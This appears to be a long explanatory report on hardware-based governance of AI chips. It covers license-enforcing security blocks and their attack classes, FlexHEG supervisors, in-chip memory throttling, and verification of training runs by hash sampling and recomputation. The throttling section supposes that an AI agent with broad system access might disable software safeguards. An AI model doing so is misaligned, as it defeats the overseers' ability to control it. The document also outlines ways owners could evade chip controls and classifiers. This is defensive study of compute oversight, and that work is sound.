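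The last kind uses no cryptography. It works like a bank asking a caller for the third and eighth letters of a password. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives a copy to the authorizer. Each nonce then specifies 50 positions, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions. Every license reveals some of the secret to the owner, so Petrie would issue these monthly and allow for about 100 in five years. At worst, they would reveal 5,000 bits, or half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and have to guess the other 25, which have 2^25 (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block waits one second after each attempt, trying them all would take 388 days.

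This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because randomly chosen positions overlap and 100 licenses would reveal only about 3,900 different bits. The attacker would still have to guess around 30 bits, which would take 34 years. But Petrie also assumes that the attacker has to answer whichever request comes up. If restarting the block produces a new request, some requests will cover mostly bits the attacker already knows, and the time could fall to days or even hours. To prevent this, the block would have to keep the same request until someone answered it, or limit how many new ones it issues.

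### Attacks and countermeasures

Petrie's threat analysis covers attacks on the blocks and on the system that issues licenses. The table below summarizes the attacks on the blocks and adds whether having many blocks helps against them.

| Class of attack | Petrie's main countermeasures | Do many blocks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old license | Nonces that never repeat | No |
| Routing work around the blocks | An audit to confirm that several blocks guard every path | Yes |
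| Disrupting a check with voltage changes or a laser | Random timing; detectors that reset the allowance | Yes, unless one disturbance affects them all |
| Editing the circuits | License logic placed close to essential logic; duplicate counters; shielded layers and enclosures | Yes |
| Extracting secrets | No stored secret in the main version; a different secret in each block of the other kinds | Yes, if the secrets differ |
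| Adding a backdoor in design or manufacture | Audits of the design; dismantling and imaging a sample of finished chips | No |
| Breaking the cryptography | Well-tested algorithms; several kinds of block | Only if the blocks differ |

The design is strongest against physical editing. The most advanced chips have features smaller than most editing tools can resolve, and an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to every chip. Ansari notes as a weakness that the blocks are spread over the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, but agrees that even states would find it uneconomic to edit thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor in the design or at the factory the more serious threat from a state. A backdoor goes into every chip in a production run. Inspecting a sample of chips is a reasonable defense against a change made at the factory, provided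 the inspectors know what the circuit should look like, but it doesn't help if the approved design already contains the flaw.

Petrie also aims to prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop lawful work, leak data or alter results. Buyers outside the authorizer's country would probably care about this most. They would have to trust the design, the factory and the installation of the keys, and Petrie acknowledges that this requires investigating all three in detail.

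### Stolen keys, outages and faulty blocks

The public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can replace it. Petrie chose this design because a key written after manufacture could be the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. But if someone steals the matching private key, every chip built for that key stays vulnerable for the rest of its life.

Using different keys for different batches limits the damage, but the manufacturer has to change the pattern it prints for each new key, so batches would probably be large. Petrie would keep the private keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without releasing the key. Petrie's other safeguard is to split the signing power among several parties, which is harder at this signing rate. If three parties have to approve every license for a million chips, each has to take part in 23,000 signatures a second, and an outage at any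 one of them stops renewals unless a fourth can step in.

Licenses that last for days protect owners against a broken connection but not against a power failure, because losing power resets the allowance to zero. A data center that lost its power and its connection in the same storm would restart with every chip locked. It would have to send its nonces out by satellite or courier and wait for the licenses. With Petrie's counter-based blocks, the authorizer can predict the nonces and could issue emergency licenses in advance, though this would bring back the hoarding problem on a small scale.

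Faults in the blocks themselves are probably a more common risk. A single locked block can spoil a computation, which hinders attackers but also means that one faulty block can disrupt an honest owner's work. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will have at least one failure, or about 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million. Petrie expects designers to manage this with the methods they already use for other standard components. One of those methods is to switch off a defective part and route work around it, which is also what an attacker wants to do. A manufacturer could probably allow such repairs at the factory and permanently disable the repair function before sale, but chips that developed faults later would have to be discarded.

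### HAWK, and algorithms that nobody can patch

If a cryptographic algorithm is broken, a software company can send out an update, but the owner of a chip with that algorithm hardwired has to buy another chip. Petrie would include blocks with several different algorithms, ideally some that can withstand quantum computers. Experts are still reviewing the quantum-resistant algorithms, as Petrie acknowledges, and one failed its review in July 2026.

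HAWK was a signature scheme in the competition that NIST, the US standards agency, opened in 2022 to find more quantum-resistant signatures. It had survived two rounds of expert scrutiny over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

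HAWK's security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses this symmetry to prove that an attacker can recover the private key by solving a standard problem in about half the number of dimensions. The problem is to find the shortest vector in a lattice, and the number of steps it takes grows exponentially with the dimension. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the estimated number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but according to Anthropic their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

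The HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn, leaving eight of the nine candidates. The competition worked as intended, since the attack came before any product used HAWK.

A chip designer who had chosen HAWK in 2025 would be much worse off, because the circuits would already be in production with a fixed key length, and doubling it would require new chips. If HAWK were only one of four algorithms used in equal numbers, 7,500 of 10,000 blocks would still be locked. The lock would hold as long as the designer had mixed the algorithms along every path instead of giving each region of the chip its own.

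An unauthorized user has to defeat every kind of block, so adding a kind that later turns out to be weak wastes some space but doesn't make the lock easier to open. HAWK is therefore a good argument for Petrie's mixture of blocks. It also shows the risk a manufacturer would take by using only one kind to save on design and testing.

The attack on HAWK doesn't affect ECDSA, for which a quantum computer is still the main known danger. Anthropic's researchers also used the model to make an attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That form has 7 rounds of scrambling, whereas the full AES-128 has 10 and the AES-256 in Petrie's design has 14. The AES attack would also require an impossible 2^105 chosen messages, so AES looks safe for now. But a block designed today would have to stay secure until well into the 2030s, and Anthropic expects AI models to keep getting better at this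 work. Since the attack on HAWK, Petrie's block without cryptography seems less eccentric than it did in 2025. It looks like sensible insurance, provided its designers solve the problem of repeated requests.

### The design at the end of 2026

No chip with security blocks exists. The closest thing to an implementation is *Security Block Architecture*, a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos, cited in Ma and Forzani's *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). Even a complete description of a circuit in code can't establish how well thousands of copies would resist an attacker with a laser.

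El-Hadedy (2026) built a related device, described in *WADJET*. It is a gate between a processor and a small AI accelerator on an FPGA (a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure). A separate board approves each job and gives it a sequence number. The gate starts a job only if the whole message is genuine and the number is higher than any it has accepted. It marks the number as used before releasing the job, so software can't run a job twice by interrupting it halfway. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and refused all 14,700 altered or repeated ones. Checking added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

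El-Hadedy also proved that, for every possible input, the gate releases nothing unless the decryption circuit has reported a valid message. A complete proof is evidently feasible for a circuit this small, which is encouraging for Petrie's design because a logical mistake there would be repeated in thousands of places on every chip. But El-Hadedy tested a single gate with a shared secret key and excluded physical attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much redundancy helps. It is closer to an extension that Petrie leaves for later, in which a license would cover only particular models or approved workloads.

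Even with a finished design, deployment would be slow. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that their hardened module would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach widespread use, as Ansari notes. If security blocks took as long and a leading firm had begun at the start of 2026, widespread use would come in mid-2031 at the earliest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) advises organizations to approach chip makers before a chip's architecture is settled, because they can't influence it afterwards. Petrie's design needs the same early cooperation, which NVIDIA, the largest supplier, has refused. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

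Old chips would lose importance fairly quickly once every new chip had security blocks. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued, the chips sold before the change would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. But they would still work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, enough for about 200 clusters of 100,000, each of which could pass 10^26 operations in a month. If nobody can verify how chips are used, Koopmanschap and Barten would keep them in monitored buildings and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site.

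Ma and Forzani raise a different objection, which would apply even if every chip had the blocks. Stopping a whole chip also stops any harmless work on it, so an authorizer with doubts about one job would have to either do nothing or halt everything on the machine. They argue that not every threat requires a complete halt, and would rather be able to slow the chip down. They also call the shutdown mechanism itself a single point of failure.

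## Programmable limits and throttling instead of a full shutdown

Some researchers have designed hardware that would be more selective than an off-switch. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would attach a small computer to each AI chip to check the chip's work against a set of rules and block only what the rules forbid. Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, have designed controls inside the chip that slow language models sharply but most other programs much less.

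### A supervisor in a sealed box

David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the idea for FlexHEG at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the first design, and a three-part study for ARIA followed in 2025.

The supervisor, or "guarantee processor", sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can record, encrypt or block the data and instructions that pass through. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could check it for backdoors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to the rest of the data center, as the most promising place for it. A data center can swap in another company's controller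 without redesigning the AI chip, as Amazon does in some of its servers. The position is also useful because each chip in a frontier run does ordinary matrix multiplications, and only the traffic between chips shows that 100,000 of them are training one model.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighboring chips would take arithmetic equal to 3% of the chip's capacity, and that encrypting only what goes to the wider network would take about 0.5%. These figures exclude delays and the work of inspecting the traffic, and Ansari still considers it an open question how much such a supervisor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies could accept a 1–2% increase in cost ordinarily and perhaps 5% if a regulation required it.

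The enclosure keeps the owner from removing the supervisor. If the supervisor only has to verify past work, seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough. To enforce a rule about future work, the enclosure would have to destroy the chip before the owner could remove the supervisor, because an owner who doesn't mind getting caught could otherwise keep using the chip without it. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which triggers capacitors that burn out the chip's circuits. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

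Heat makes such a box hard to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure needs air holes or coolant pipes, which an attacker could also use. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam with no straight path to the inside. A single box around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but nobody could replace a broken chip without opening it. When they wrote, only four devices on sale held the highest US government rating for this kind of protection, and all four were made for cryptography. They think states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

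### A cap of 10^26 operations, step by step

Firmware licenses limit each chip separately, whereas FlexHEG could count the operations of a whole run. Suppose the rule is that no workload may exceed 10^26 operations. Petrie and Aarne's method would work roughly as follows:

1. Each chip switches off for long enough to clear its memory. When it restarts, its supervisor creates a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
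2. The supervisor counts the chip's operations, using the chip's own counters, the instructions it receives or its power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the supervisor attaches a log that lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving supervisor merges this log with its own. If both list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
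5. Each supervisor adds up its log and halts its chip when the total reaches 10^26.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, so the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would need about 3 megabytes. That cluster would reach the cap after 29 days.

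Its owner might then save the half-trained model, restart every chip at zero and load the model as if it were new data. To prevent this, the supervisor would accept a large file from outside only if an auditor had vouched for its origin or its digital fingerprint had been on record for, say, three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations in steps would then take at least 30 months. Ten runs actually have only nine waits between them, or 27 months, but on the example cluster the runs themselves would add more than nine months, bringing the total to about three years. Without the rule, it would take less than ten months. Honest developers would face the same wait whenever they wanted to train on new data that no auditor had vouched for.

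The cap would hardly affect most other uses. Running a finished model also adds to the count, but a separate server with eight such chips would take about a century to add 10^25 operations.

The hardware count would differ slightly from the legal one. It includes everything that could have influenced a model, so it would cover the training of a larger "parent" model, which the European Commission's guidelines exclude. It might also miss failed attempts at producing synthetic data, which the guidelines include. A developer could also train several models, each below the cap, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Petrie and colleagues concede that the supervisors could not easily detect this. They expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest taking that into account when setting limits.

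### Who can change the rules

A supervisor that accepts new rules is only as trustworthy as the people who write them. Ordinary firmware needs only the manufacturer's signature, but a FlexHEG device could require signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorized parties. Petrie and Aarne would require a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a number, such as the cap, within an agreed range. An update could also change who signs future updates.

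Petrie and colleagues address the fear of arbitrary power mainly by proposing that several major states approve every rule, which would make it difficult for any one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. The rules would also generally be the same for every device, so whoever sets them could not easily single out one owner. These safeguards are a real restraint, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the ARIA study, describes a way around them. A majority of states could target one country by passing a rule that applies equally to every device but slows a type of chip or model used mainly by that country.

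Large states would therefore want enough votes to block a change, which takes *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs seven of ten votes, for example, a state would have to hold four. The study's basic arrangement goes further by requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each change. The drawback is that no rule can be stricter than the most risk-tolerant member will accept.

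Rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners couldn't keep using an old version. But if every approver had to sign the replacement, any one of them could make every chip lock down by refusing. The study would therefore allow a majority to extend the current rules unchanged. However, if three approvers agreed on a stricter cap, two of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of their own data centers. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government could claim that those chips had gone missing.

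Another safeguard is a permanent set of baseline rules, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose current rules had expired would still work in small clusters or run models already approved as safe. The signatories could never take these uses away, but they also couldn't force owners to install a correction if the baseline contained a mistake.

Dalrymple originally hoped for much stronger protection, with devices that enforced the rules without reporting to anyone, no need for any authority to know who owned them, and a ban on later rules that would remove these protections. By 2025 he and his coauthors had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define "backdoor" precisely enough for a computer to reject every update that contains one. New enclosures would also need occasional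 inspections, which require a register of where the chips are. FlexHEG could still apply the same rules to everyone, but it probably could not keep owners anonymous.

### Licenses aimed at one owner

A chip cannot detect some good reasons to stop a user, such as a failed audit or a stolen shipment. Petrie and colleagues therefore allow for discretionary licenses, which an authority can refuse to a particular owner. The authority could require these licenses only for very large training runs. Even so, it would have the kind of power over individuals that uniform rules are meant to avoid.

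Involving several governments can make this power harder or easier to use. Suppose five states hold keys. If a license from any one of them is enough, a chip stops only when all five refuse. This protects owners from a hostile government, but a single lenient one can keep anybody's chips running. If all five have to sign, any one of them can stop anybody's chips. If three of the five have to sign, it takes three states to allow a use and three to prevent it.

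Besides agreeing on a number, the states would need to choose the signatories, oversee the factories that install the keys, and decide what happens when one government doesn't answer. Ansari gives the taxonomy's lowest grade, speculative, to proposals for several parties to approve training runs with their signatures, because there is no prototype and these questions remain open.

States that had consented might later change their minds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this as a choice between two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first does not pay if

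**W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking first < 1**

If *W* is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56%. The result also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. A state that expected tolerable terms if it lost would have more reason to break the agreement.

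In the model, enforcing rules in hardware is risky because a state that secretly found a way around them could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips remained restricted. If the devices only verified what each side was doing, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected a breach. The study concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. Such an agreement would also give governments no new power to stop anyone's chips, which makes verification the more convincing use of FlexHEG.

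### Slowing AI work in the memory system

In their July 2026 paper, Ma and Forzani address a different danger, that an AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on might disable software safeguards. They therefore put the controls in circuits that software cannot reach. They concentrate on how to slow the chip and leave others to decide when to intervene.

Their controls restrict the chip's memory, because an AI chip is fast only if data keeps arriving. The L2 cache holds recently used data for the whole chip, while each core has a smaller store called shared memory. A language model uses these differently in its two phases. It first processes the prompt all at once, reusing the same data many times. It then writes the answer one token at a time and spends much of that phase waiting for data from memory. The table shows how much each phase slowed when the researchers cut a resource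 to an eighth of its normal level or made a delay eight times longer.

| Control | Loss when reading the prompt | Loss when writing the answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close off part of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay requests to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the L2 cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Limit simultaneous access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |

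Slowing both phases severely therefore takes at least two controls. All four controls together need about 26,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, which is a negligible number on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The controls act quickly. Limiting shared memory took full effect within about 5,000 clock ticks. Closing off part of the cache took about 80,000 ticks, or 57 microseconds at the chip's clock speed, because old data stayed usable until new data replaced it. The paper gives this time as 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error in the units.

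All these slowdowns come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. Ma and Forzani simulated the main operations of three language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, and added up the running times to estimate the effect on each full model. The pattern was much the same for all three.

They ran six sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and data format conversion to test the effect on other work. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than the language model. The shared-memory control also slowed one of the six, a physics-style simulation that relies on the same memory. Switching off cores, a cruder alternative, slowed nearly everything. These results are encouraging, but six sample programs are thin evidence of how the controls would affect a national laboratory's work. The controls also target programs by their memory use, not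 their purpose, so they would slow a harmless chatbot as much as a dangerous agent.

Ma and Forzani tested only the use of finished models. Training also consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so the controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too. If the 80% loss carried over, the 29-day run would take about five months. At the 1% speed that RAND proposed for unlicensed chips, it would take eight years. An owner with five times as many chips could make up for an 80% loss, so throttling is better at giving investigators time than at enforcing a cap.

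The trigger is a weaker part of the proposal. Ma and Forzani suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed command, but they acknowledge that the AI or the chip's owner might try to block it. As with an off-switch, a designer could solve this by making full speed depend on a license. The chip would then slow down if a renewal didn't arrive. For an honest owner with a broken connection, this is a milder penalty than a complete halt.

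### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Several appear in more than one row below because a simple version is ready sooner than a secure one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; power monitoring; recognizing AI workloads when users cooperate; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspension of cloud accounts; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs |
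| Near-term, with engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; location checks in software; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on networking; wider controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | On-chip operation counters; FlexHEG; cryptographic proof of training; attestation of whole workloads; attestation that can resist states; hardware off-switches; remote disabling; licenses enforced by hardware |
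| Speculative | Signatures from several parties to approve a training run; networking limits built into chips |

These grades come from a review of published work and follow the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The review predates Ma and Forzani's paper, but their throttle exists only in simulation, so it would presumably belong in the research group too.

The mechanisms most needed for a treaty between rivals are mainly in the lower half of the table. For domestic rules, Ansari suggests starting with the performance counters already in chips such as the H100. Nvidia designed these for debugging and they are accessible through firmware, so they suit companies that cooperate. Ansari would reserve enclosed supervisors for international verification, and argues that they needn't be unbreakable as long as cheating costs a company more than compliance and a state can't tamper with its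 chips without leaving evidence.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Their own estimates make that look unlikely. They estimated that an outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that an add-on version could follow in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing servers. A version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older hardware at the frontier. If that work began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older hardware between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that a prototype was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but it was never meant to meet the full security requirements.

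### Complexity, new openings for attack and false alarms

O'Gara and colleagues were similarly cautious after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They found no settled way to resist tampering by a state, protect trade secrets, or handle the variety of chips and networks that developers use. They still favor starting the research now, because hardware takes years to change and governments can decide later whether to use the mechanisms. To limit the burden, they would target the few companies that train frontier models. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

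FlexHEG's flexibility is also its main security weakness. Petrie's security blocks do one fixed job, and in their main version they hold no secrets. FlexHEG's guarantee processor runs updatable software, stores private keys, and may be able to read everything in the AI chip's memory, including the weights of a valuable model. A flaw in that software could expose every device that uses it. Even a single compromised supervisor would hold keys that let an attacker read messages from the chips that send it data, or forge messages in their name. Publishing the design helps both honest reviewers and attackers find such flaws.

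Misclassified workloads are a problem for any rule about the kind of work a chip does. Counting operations is fairly objective, but a rule against large-scale reinforcement learning, for example, requires software that can recognize it. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose a supervisor is right 95% of the time about both permitted and prohibited jobs, and 10 jobs in every 1,000 are prohibited. It would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly stop about 50 lawful ones. To show that a stopped job was lawful, a company might have to reveal what it was working on. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the company reproduce the error with a different, harmless program instead.

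Deliberate evasion is harder to handle. An owner who has a copy of the classifier can keep altering a prohibited job until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but rival states are unlikely to accept secret software in a device whose appeal depends on openness. Petrie and Aarne propose rechecking old logs with improved classifiers, so that a cheater could never be sure of having escaped detection. This would deter owners who fear discovery, but not those who need only a few months' head start. For the longer term, they would prefer developers to declare each step of a computation and supervisors to recompute a random sample. Supervisors would then check a specific claim about a workload instead of guessing what it is.

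## Checking what a training run did: logs, sampling and inspection

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit designed a verification system based on declaring work and recomputing samples of it. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The system would let a government find out what large numbers of AI chips had been doing, at home or in a rival state, without learning the developers' secrets. It exempts consumer devices and doesn't need an off-switch.

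Ansari points out that the compute rules of the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

### From a fingerprint to a training record

Shavit's system relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. The system would work roughly as follows:

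1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory and stores its hash where the owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run. It contains the code, the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register and read the hashes stored on them.
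4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training record that accounts for the weights behind it.
5. A verifier recomputes parts of that record on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the run obeyed the rules.

A hash that matches no record suggests an undeclared run. A large model uses many chips, so inspectors need to find only one to start questioning the whole run.

The first step is the most exposed to tampering because, as with firmware licensing, the owner has the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's security hardware. Some such flaws are permanent, so removing them would mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000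 each would cost $120 billion.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a hidden run uses 1,000 of the million chips on a register. A chip drawn at random has a 99.9% chance of having nothing to do with it. If inspectors draw *n* chips, then

**chance of catching the run = 1 − 0.999^n**

With 2,300 chips the chance is 90%, and with 4,600 it is 99%. Smaller runs take more work to find:

| Chips in the hidden run, out of a million | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
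|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 22,800 | 45,000 |

An owner can use fewer chips only by taking longer. At 40% utilization, reaching 10^26 operations within a year takes about 7,900 H100s, and inspectors would need to check only 290 chips to have a 90% chance of finding one used in the run. Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10^23 operations, which 47 H100s could perform in a year. Having the same chance of detecting a run of that size today could take about 48,000 inspections, nearly 5% of the register. That is probably not worthwhile for a model as old as Chinchilla, but a rule that covered similarly small runs would require about as many inspections.

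As training methods improve, dangerous models can be trained on fewer chips, which moves them down the table. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run that takes 1,000 chips now would take about 110 two years from now, and the sample needed for a 90% chance of detecting it would grow from 2,300 to about 20,500.

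To find a hidden run of 1,000 chips, inspectors have to check about 0.23% of the chips on the register, almost regardless of its size. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, that is 46,500 chips, many of them running paid work.

Inspectors can also spread their checks over several visits. If the hidden run lasts six months, checking a different 384 chips each month gives the same 90% chance of finding it overall, with a 32% chance in each round. Checking 2,300 every month gives a 90% chance in the first month and 99% by the end of the second, and the run has a one in a million chance of escaping all six rounds. Inspectors would need to check more chips if snapshots were infrequent, and twice as many if only half of the chips in the run had saved a snapshot of it.

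These figures hold only if the register is complete, owners can't influence which chips are sampled, and the chips' logs are accurate. If any of these conditions isn't met, sampling more chips doesn't make up for it.

### What recomputation can prove

Shavit's last step is a variant of "proof-of-learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saves intermediate states of the model and records which data was used after each one. The verifier then repeats selected steps and checks whether the results match the record. A convincing record establishes which data and code produced a model and how much compute it took. It can't show that the developer trained nothing else, so Shavit's scheme also needs the snapshots. The model's safety has to be tested separately.

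Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier again checks a random sample. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 10,000 stretches, saves a checkpoint at the start of each, and falsifies 1% of them. Recomputing 230 random stretches gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false stretch, and takes 1,000 H100s about 67 days. With 100,000 shorter stretches, the same number of checks takes less than a week, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone in those 100,000 checkpoints would fill 81,000 terabytes.

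The recomputed weights will rarely match the originals exactly, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software or the way the work is grouped. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can accumulate.

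A verifier therefore has to compare the weights themselves and accept small differences, rather than hash its own result and look for a match. This tolerance gives a dishonest developer some leeway. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to present results it never computed, and that catching this takes further tests.

Exact replay is difficult in training systems tuned for speed, according to *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training. Exact replay is becoming easier for finished models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast systems for running models already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. It also cites DeepSeek, which in 2026 published software that makes a frontier model fully reproducible, apparently with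 little loss of speed. The verifier would still need the same type of chip as the developer. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would take around 10,000 times the resources of the original computation.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a more rigorous cryptographic alternative. They show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts them with replaying checkpoints, which takes little computation but offers only statistical assurance. Zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models. Statistical assurance seems good enough for a rule about very large runs, since a developer would have to falsify a good deal of the record to hide one.

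### Keeping the developer's secrets

A training record contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal, so Shavit proposes that the verifier examine it in a "trusted cluster", a small data center that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could share a facility for verification. The verifier supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the results. The developer, or its government, controls the building's exits and communications and allows out only an agreed amount of information, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". It also watches the staff and searches them for storage devices when they leave.

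Building such a place could take years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests it might have to be in a neutral country, and says both sides would need to believe that no supplier, from Nvidia to the memory makers, had put a backdoor in the machines. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing on a smaller scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot used the security features of existing chips to run safety evaluations without exposing either side's material.

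### Checks that don't rely on the chip

Rival states may not trust each other's chips at all. Baker and colleagues used published research and 18 interviews to look for ways around this. They break verification into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work comply with the rules? Did known data centers do anything else? Are there data centers that nobody declared? They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices, and three on people.

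One kind of separate device is a network tap, which copies data as it passes along a cable. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one for the connections between a data center and the outside world. It would work much like Shavit's snapshots. The tap hashes all traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, which a trusted facility checks by replaying the work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

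Neither side has to trust the other's electronics to use the device. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibers, give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes. Washington and Beijing therefore would not need to find one processor that both accept.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second. A single cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much, but they cite existing equipment that processes traffic at such speeds. The larger problem is that taps at the edge of a data center don't directly reveal the computation inside it, so someone could secretly train a model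 there as long as the results stayed in the building. Tapping the cables between chips would help, but tapping all of them would require redesigning some of the most advanced networking hardware.

Power meters can give a rough indication of the computing done inside the building. The verifier estimates how much electricity the declared jobs should have used and compares this with the metered total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that is consistent with a given power record. The limit is much lower if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

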